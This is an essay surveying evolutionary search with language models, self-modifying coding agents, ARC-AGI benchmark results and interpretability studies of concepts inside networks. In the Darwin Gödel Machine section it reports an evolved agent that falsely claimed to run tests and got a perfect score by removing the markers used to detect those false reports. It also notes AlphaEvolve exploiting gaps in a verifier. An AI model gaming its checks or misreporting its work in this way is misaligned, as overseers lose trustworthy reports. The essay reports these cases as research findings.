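The task was to find short patterns in DNA where particular proteins bind. The system wrote a program that beat STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. Its average score was 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. It was also 11 times faster.

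Smith then registered a plan to test which parts of the method had helped, and compared ten versions of the loop with the best of 15 fresh attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten did no better than one set of fresh attempts. The full scientific method did worse and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The model's predictions were usually too optimistic and never became more accurate. The best version showed the model only the problem, the test, the starting program and its last attempt.

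That minimal loop won clearly on the data used during the search, but its advantage disappeared on data held back until the end:

| Search method | Best score on held-back data |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.874 |
| Full scientific method | 0.877 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.862 |
| CodeEvolve, another evolutionary system | 0.862 |
| CodeEvolve with added advice on framing the problem | 0.882 |

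The programs that scored nearly perfectly during the search did badly here because they had adapted to the test used in the search rather than to the problem. They scored around 0.6 or returned no answer.

Smith concludes that the model was recombining what it had learned in training, and that no method reliably got beyond that. The experiment is careful, but it has one author, one task and one main model, and the runs were short. It is also hard to say what lies "beyond" a model's training. Smith uses the best of about 200 fresh attempts as the standard, but that attempt would itself have been a new and useful program.

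Keeping intermediate results should matter most when success takes many steps. Suppose a solution needs 15 changes, each of which the model proposes once in 100 attempts. If each change raises the score, a search that keeps them needs about 1,500 attempts. A search that starts afresh every time needs all 15 at once, which happens about once in 10^30 attempts. The gap is smaller in practice because a model can make several good changes together. But most of the tasks in these comparisons seem to need few steps. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so evolution had few changes to accumulate.

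### Agents that rewrite their own code

Evolutionary search can also modify the software that does the programming. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

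The search evolves a coding agent's harness, the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and turns. The model's weights stay the same. The search picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads a record of its failures, chooses an improvement and edits its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

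After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing among them. When the researchers always built on the latest version instead of keeping an archive, it reached only 23% on SWE-bench, so keeping a varied population made a large difference, unlike in many of the mathematical comparisons. When the agent that made the changes stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score was 39%.

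The run took about two weeks, cost around $22,000, and produced an agent roughly as good as the best openly available ones designed by people. Some versions also cheated. One was supposed to stop falsely reporting that it had run its tests, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these reports.

Wenyi Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine also evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhaotian Weng and colleagues let agents share what they had learned across lineages and reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for the best harness designed by people.

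These agents do improve themselves, but researchers chose the tasks and how to score them. A better harness improves a model's performance without giving it new knowledge. So far, the improved agents have scored about as well as human-designed ones on the same test, except on Polyglot, where Weng and colleagues' agent did much better. Getting better at fixing software helps an agent edit itself, because it is software too, but getting better at skills unrelated to programming has no such direct benefit.

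### Inherited ideas and verifiers

Critics say that the ideas in these systems come from the human writing used to train the model. Georgiev and colleagues partly agree. They think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. In one case, its construction closely resembled one in an earlier paper. The researchers hadn't supplied that paper, but the model may have been trained on it.

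People also contribute when setting up the search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of *q* × *q* points. Without hints, it left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that about *q*^1.5 points could be left out, but not how, and it soon found ways to do it. For a grid about 10,000 points wide, that is roughly ten times as many, ignoring constant factors. The researchers say that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users did. Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours at most to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

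How people divide up a problem can matter as much as the search. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) addressed the problem of packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.930, and conventional optimisation software then reached 3.925 without a language model. *ImprovEvolve* used a language model to evolve three separate functions, which create an arrangement, improve it and perturb it, and combined them in a standard search method. This reduced the side length to 3.9245. The same evolved program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, whereas a program evolved in the usual way produced overlapping hexagons when tried on 12.

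Proponents reply that human inventors also start from inherited knowledge. Einstein used the geometry of curved spaces that nineteenth-century mathematicians had developed, and general relativity is no less an achievement for it. I think this answers the objection that the results aren't new, because no text contained the 512-point cap set. It doesn't show whether such a search could have built up the inherited knowledge itself. People developed mathematics over thousands of years without an earlier civilisation's work to learn from, and none of these experiments attempts anything similar.

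The critics also point out that the method needs a verifier. All the successes above had one, and even small gaps in a verifier can let invalid answers through. When Georgiev and colleagues checked a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve found answers that violated it between those points. However, language models with a verifier can also find new results without evolutionary search. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems, mostly unsolved, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results.

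There may be no such check for a new concept, which is the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe. The symmetry in FunSearch's program suggests a partial way round this. The symmetry had no score of its own, but it helped with something that did, much as the simpler functions in Avida served as parts of a harder one. People had to notice the symmetry, but in the later work Deep Think made some of the observations itself. While proving that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions worked, it found a connection with elliptic curves, from another part of mathematics, that explained the odd form of the formula for the set's size. The explanation was not needed to pass any verifier. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

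## Tests of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles

AlphaEvolve may make thousands of attempts at a single problem, while a person can often work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from two or three examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that tests should capture this difference, because intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, which a high level of skill doesn't demonstrate.

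### Skill, knowledge and practice

A developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task. To get a strong chess program, programmers can write in what experts know, or have the program play millions of games against itself. Neither tells us how quickly the program would pick up a different game. Chollet's measure therefore takes account of what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. Leaving out some weighting factors, it is the average over a range of tasks of

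skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalising depends on two programs, the shortest one that handles the practice cases and the shortest one that handles the test cases. It is the amount of extra information needed to turn the first program into the second, as a fraction of the second program's length, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the first program already handles the test cases, the difficulty is 0 and the system earns no credit for passing.

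No computer can calculate the lengths of shortest programs in general, so nobody can work out a system's exact score. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should choose tasks that nobody can practise for and keep the knowledge those tasks assume to a stated minimum.

Natural selection does very badly by this standard, since its experience consists of every life that any animal has lived. But the formula is used to rate the learner, and the people whom selection produced learn quickly. A wasteful search can find an efficient learner, so if AutoML-Zero found a good algorithm, the trillions of candidates it searched would not count against that algorithm.

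### A puzzle with green outlines

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), uses grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle from the public set opens with this pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and the dots are black:

```
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
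. . G . . .         . . G . . .
. G . G . .    →    . G Y G . .
. . G . G .         . . G Y G .
. . . G . .         . . . G . .
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
```

The rule "turn a black square yellow if it has green on all four sides" fits this pair. Other examples rule it out because they have larger outlines with many black squares inside, all of which turn yellow. The intended rule is to fill whatever the green lines enclose, so outlines with a gap stay empty.

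Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* why the format is awkward for machines. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't code the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary neural network training. To keep the test fair, the rules rely only on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting, and same versus different. Solvers get two guesses per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests based on these tests.

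ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its designers removed the puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, tested the rest on people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. According to Case and Danger, most people can still solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people who were also new to the game. To score 100%, a system must finish every level in no more actions than that baseline.

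This comes closer to Chollet's definition because it counts experience within the game. But an ordinary person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### How the scores rose

Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), notes that language models took four years to go from 0% on ARC-AGI-1, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, so the format was familiar, but not on the test puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that contest entries, which have to run on limited hardware, had improved from 33% to 55.5% that year.

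Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, but soon rose. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later Yi-Chia Chen's scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). These scores are hard to explain by memorised answers, because the puzzles were hidden and Chen's system ran offline, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms. They also didn't depend on huge spending during the test, because the contest limit was $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*).

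On ARC-AGI-3, the best language model score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Two scores for one model

Both scores come from the same model on the same games. The difference is the harness, or surrounding software. In the standard harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Faisal gives later scores:

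| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it could no longer see the oldest moves. When its reasoning was kept and long conversations were summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

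*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit for the result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, though on a different set of games, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% must come from the newer model. The harness also added no knowledge of the games. It let the model keep what it had already worked out, which people do without help.

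The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if nobody developed them for this test and any customer can use them. Different settings make companies harder to compare, but he accepts this as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. His position seems right for the question of what machines can learn to do. Sol's 7.8% in July reflected a memory fault as well as the model's ability, so it was not a reliable measure of the limits of machine learning.

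The standard scores are still informative, because a model that always wrote down what it would need later should do nearly as well with notes alone, and none of these models does. Extra thinking makes up for some of the loss. Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while its score with preserved reasoning stayed above 98%.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Deutsch's graduate student had to write a small language for walking before the search could begin, but Astra devised its own language for games whose rules nobody had told it. It had learned logic and programming from people's writing, though, so it was adapting known kinds of notation rather than inventing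 notation from nothing.

Other harnesses contain a good deal of human thought about the test. Zeng and colleagues have a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. With the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached about 99% on the public games. The procedure reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result. The models' weights never changed, but people supplied a method of investigation that Astra came up with unprompted.

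On smaller hardware, changes to the harness improve scores but leave them low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an openly available model whose first versions kept restarting the games without finding a goal and scored at most 0.27%. Faster text generation, a way to play through code and a persistent store of facts raised its score to 10.98% on hidden games.

### Evolution without a neural network

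The clearest evidence on evolutionary search comes from AlexNot, a program that Case and Danger built in 2026 to see how far they could get without any neural network. It evolves a population of candidate programs to find one that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid.

The score is based on compression, so a candidate scores better if it is simpler and leaves fewer errors. As a made-up example, suppose that describing a grid square by square takes 100 units. A 20-unit program that gets ten squares wrong, with 2 units per correction, takes 40 units in total. A 30-unit program with no errors takes only 30, so it scores better. AlexNot keeps a range of candidate answers, weighted by how plausible they are, rather than choosing just one.

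Compression gives the search partial credit for a half-formed concept, at least in puzzles like these. In the puzzle with the green outlines, the rule "green on all four sides" would fill the smallest holes correctly and miss the larger ones, so it would score better than no rule at all. The rule is a rough first version of "enclosed", but small edits may not lead from one to the other, because checking four neighbours and tracing a whole region require quite different programs. The method also needs the finished grids for comparison, and for a scientist looking for a new theory, the only equivalent is data.

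AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, equivalent to 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, or less than half a cent for the whole set. Case and Danger consider the score comparable to those of the top three contest entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because its developers could study the public puzzles, while the contest puzzles were hidden.

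Case and Danger also built knowledge into the search, using hand-written pattern-matchers to steer it towards promising programs. These are based on the shared human ideas that the tests assume. Deutsch would say that much of the discovery happened when people wrote the pattern-matchers, and he would have a point, because someone who knows that the answer will involve shapes, counting and movement has ruled out nearly every possible program. But every puzzle has its own rule, which Case and Danger did not write, and AlexNot finds for itself how to combine the ideas. They also adapted the approach to recover known differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, so it isn't limited to coloured grids.

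*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) presents another evolutionary solver without a neural network, which also does poorly when rules are combined. With up to 64 minutes per puzzle, it solved 110 of the 400 public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It did worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles combine rules. The paper suggests that the solver needs a better way to combine rules, since simply allowing more combinations makes the search unmanageable.

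Small networks can also learn from the puzzles alone. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half. It beat the evolutionary solver on ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest leaderboard. Evolution without networks costs very little to run, but gradient descent has scored higher, even without a large language model.

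AlexNot and the 2025 winner, a neural system, seem to do well on different puzzles. When Case and Danger combined them, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

### Evolving programs and instructions with a language model

Other solvers let a language model propose the candidates, as AlphaEvolve does. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes one from late 2024. The model wrote Python programs for a puzzle, and the software ran them on the example pairs. The software then gave the best programs back to the model as parents, along with their mistakes, and asked it to write improved versions.

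This solver scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The same model answering directly had scored 14%, so the loop around it greatly improved the score. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from breeding. Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43%, mainly by having a different model, GPT-4o, write a very large number of programs and keeping those that fitted the examples, so testing many attempts evidently accounts for a large part of the gain.

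A year later, Berman kept the evolutionary loop but evolved English instructions instead of Python programs. Many of the puzzles' rules are easy to describe but awkward to program, and models could now follow written instructions reliably. A second set of model calls tested each candidate by applying its instructions to the examples. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that this version also took first place. Because the instructions state a rule in ordinary language, this is about as close as any of these searches has come to evolving a concept in the everyday sense, though interpreting them depended mostly on the model's understanding of English.

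Berman also mentions that o3 easily beat the first record two weeks after the score came out. That record had come from an evolutionary loop around a weaker model.

Search can also improve the model. In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, a language model evolves programs for the puzzles, then trains by gradient descent on the record of that search to improve its next proposals. ARC Prize credits it with up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, without a special puzzle language or a collection of human solutions. This partly answers the complaint that such systems only reuse what people wrote, because the new training data came from the search, although the starting model had learned to program from human code.

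*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to one puzzle in response to feedback. Evolving a population is one way to do that. According to IntuitionLabs, an evolutionary system from the company Imbue, called "Darwinian Evolver", scored 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026. The same page lists 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, so a leading model could solve most of those puzzles without an evolutionary loop around it.

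*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that had reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 by December. The entry uses an openly available language model with 176 billion weights. Several agents write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests hypotheses a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

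This involves variation and testing, but Frieder describes no population that breeds over generations. Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's hardware. One entry for each test also used weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

Evolution therefore helped most when the models were weak. As they improved, they began to propose, test and discard ideas within their own reasoning, so an outer evolutionary loop added less. Campbell would have counted that reasoning as variation and selection too. On that view, selection still takes place, but inside a model trained by gradient descent, and no one had to program a population or a crossover rule.

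### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. For example, the rule "green on all four sides" would give the right answer for any test grid that contained only small holes.

In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested several models, including o3, on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. They asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, relied on an unintended pattern that happened to fit, or was wrong. When the models received the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules expressed the intended concept much less often than people's did.

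The text format encourages such shortcuts because it represents each colour as a number. A model may base its rule on the numbers going up where a person would notice that the shapes get bigger. With images, the models got far fewer grids right, but many of their rules captured the intended concept, which they then failed to apply correctly. Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of the concepts, depending on the format.

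This is good evidence that the 2025 scores overstated how much the models reasoned like people. It doesn't give a rate for Astra or Fable 5.2, which are much stronger. The games should also be harder to pass by accident, since a mistaken rule eventually predicts the wrong result and leads to extra moves. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, which also suggests that its passes were not accidental. But nobody counted how often those rules matched the designers' own, and answering the objection would require such a count. Harnesses that make a model write its rules as programs would make the check fairly easy.

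A shortcut isn't always a failure of abstraction. If two rules fit every example, the one the puzzle's author had in mind is no more correct than the other. People tend to pick the author's rule because they share the author's inductive bias. A machine that picks the other rule may lack the concept, or it may have a different one that works as well. Researchers can tell which only by testing it on new cases where the two rules give different answers.

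Models may also score well because they are familiar with the test. Chollet and colleagues argue that the models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covered the subject, and that this allows a new kind of overfitting even when the test puzzles are secret. Testers noticed Gemini 3 using the puzzles' customary colour names, although its prompt contained only numbers. Its training data evidently included material about ARC. Familiarity with the format and the usual types of rule is far from knowing the answers, but Chollet's formula counts it in the denominator, as part of prior knowledge and experience.

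Nobody has measured all the experience a large language model draws on when it learns a new task. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice that came before. The recent scores show that machines can now learn new rules from very little evidence, but not that they learn as efficiently as people when all earlier training is counted. That part of Chollet's original challenge is still open.

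### Old ideas in new combinations

These tests measure whether a solver can transfer concepts to new puzzles and combine them. A solver has to recognise enclosure, for example, even though it looks different in every grid. ARC-AGI-2 also requires solvers to combine several rules, which is where the small networks of Willkomm and colleagues failed. Systems built on machine learning have scored more than 90% on hidden puzzles, so it is no longer tenable to claim that they can't do either.

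The results also count against Larson's argument that such systems can't perform abduction. Inferring a hidden rule from its effects is abduction in Peirce's sense, and in the games a solver must also infer the goal. Larson could reply that the puzzles use only familiar ideas, which is true. Chollet designed them to assume nothing beyond what nearly everyone knows, so a good solution never needs an idea that people don't already have.

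ARC Prize is working on a new test, ARC-AGI-4. According to Faisal, it should appear in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

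## Evidence of concepts inside trained networks

The rule a model gives for a puzzle may not be the one it used. Researchers can check which rule it used more directly, because they can read and change any number inside a network while it runs. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent.

### Reading a concept out and changing it

Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers usually look for a concept as a weighted sum of these numbers:

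concept score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the activities of the layer's units. The researchers choose the weights *v*₁ to *v*ₙ so that the score is high when the input contains the concept and low when it doesn't. If the same weights work on new inputs, the layer carries information about the concept.

That proves little by itself, because a network may carry information that it never uses. The formula may also be calculating the answer itself. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a complicated enough formula could calculate the position from a list of moves, without the network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activity, and reading them out can't show which one the network relies on.

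Researchers therefore also change the activity thought to represent a concept and check whether the output changes accordingly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced that answer, although the model also had such a link.

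### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for the smallest set of weights for which

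score at each step of the preferred line ≥ score at the same step of the rejected line.

To filter the resulting candidates, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games explained them too well.

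Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each round had 12 puzzles, or 16 for the fourth player.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
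| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though the fourth player gained only one puzzle. There was no untaught group for comparison, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a more advanced square, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

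The study is good evidence against the view that a trained network can only reuse what people already knew. People gave AlphaZero the rules, the design of the network and the method of looking ahead, but not these strategies. However, chess has a perfect verifier, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. AlphaZero also produced only moves, and the grandmasters worked out the reasons for them.

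The evidence that AlphaZero itself uses these concepts is less direct. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the activity for a theme, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, but they tested this on themes that chess players already knew.

### Symbols that nobody programmed

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether abstract thought needs built-in machinery for handling symbols, such as the *x* in algebra, which can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbol-handling machinery in Llama 3 70B, an openly available language model. They gave the model sequences of random words that followed a pattern, such as "dog lamp dog, river cup river, moon key", and asked for the next word. The pattern in this example is ABA, so the answer is "moon". Other problems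 used the pattern ABB. The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words were random, knowing which words usually occur together would not have helped.

The work is done by attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues found three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words within each example and mark the role of each. The second "dog" gets the role A because it matches the first.
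2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To test the first stage, the researchers wrote pairs of problems in which the same word ended an example but played a different role, as "dog" does in "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Copying the heads' activity from one problem into the other pushed the model towards the answer required by the other rule. As the researchers switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of a correct answer soon fell to zero. To get the same effect from other heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them.

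The activity still contained some information about the particular words, so the symbols were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

Llama 3 might have needed attention heads to develop these symbols, or only the right data. To find out, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns. Their main measure was the flip rate. They took the average activity for each role, replaced A's average with B's or the reverse at the end of the example, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. A network that uses the roles should switch every time.

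| What they varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Size of vocabulary, with two rules | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

The networks trained on only 200 examples failed on new problems, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The networks with 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly, but mostly without using roles. Li and Webb found that some networks of this kind relied on which words usually filled which role. When every word had appeared in only one role during training, these networks did well on ordinary tests but failed when the roles were reversed. Networks with small vocabularies eventually developed the symbolic method after much longer training.

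Plain layered networks without attention heads showed the same signs of symbols when the data were varied enough. Like Llama 3, the small networks with attention heads had symbol abstraction heads, but they replaced the two later stages with a single operation that moved the right word into the position from which the network reads its answer.

This is the strongest recent evidence that training can produce abstraction without anyone designing it in. It also identifies a cause, which is that variety made the shortcut stop working, as it did for the evolved programs in AutoML-Zero. But an ABA pattern is about as simple as an abstract rule can be, and the result doesn't show that varied data would lead a network to a concept as complicated as entropy.

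### One meaning in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues studied richer concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they built a stand-in for parts of the model from 30 million "features", which more often correspond to one recognisable thing. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses about what the model might be doing, then tested them by changing activity inside the real model.

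In one test, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that seemed to carry the shared meaning, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original question. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer, without disturbing the other parts. This is good evidence that the model combines separate concepts, although the switch to synonyms needed activity about six times as strong as normal.

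Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in other models, the share of units common to several languages rose over successive generations, and that switching these units off did disproportionate damage.

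Some features also transferred to very different tasks. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. On the second path, one feature represented the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, because the year depended on the same sum. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had learned from human writing but had not used.

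### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though it produces one word at a time. In a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to select a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

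The model's line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the line ended with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending with "green". The earlier words also changed to lead up to the new ending. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word they inserted 70% of the time.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the questions they tried, and they published the successes. The work shows that the model has shared concepts and sometimes plans ahead, but not how much of its behaviour depends on either.

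### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues provide the best-known evidence on the other side. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. But good predictions don't require an understanding of gravity. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law that also applies to other problems.

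The researchers tested the trained network by giving it a little data about a new quantity and seeing how it filled in the rest. The new quantity always depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the variables that matter in Newton's physics. If the network had organised its knowledge around these, it should have given similar answers for planets in similar states. Often it didn't, and it gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

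They then trained the network further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. A program called PySR, which itself evolves formulas, looked for the equation that best described the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different equations, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. When PySR analysed a predictor that had the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time, so the fault wasn't in PySR.

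Networks trained on moves from the board game Othello did something similar. They usually chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with the wrong pieces but the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves in training.

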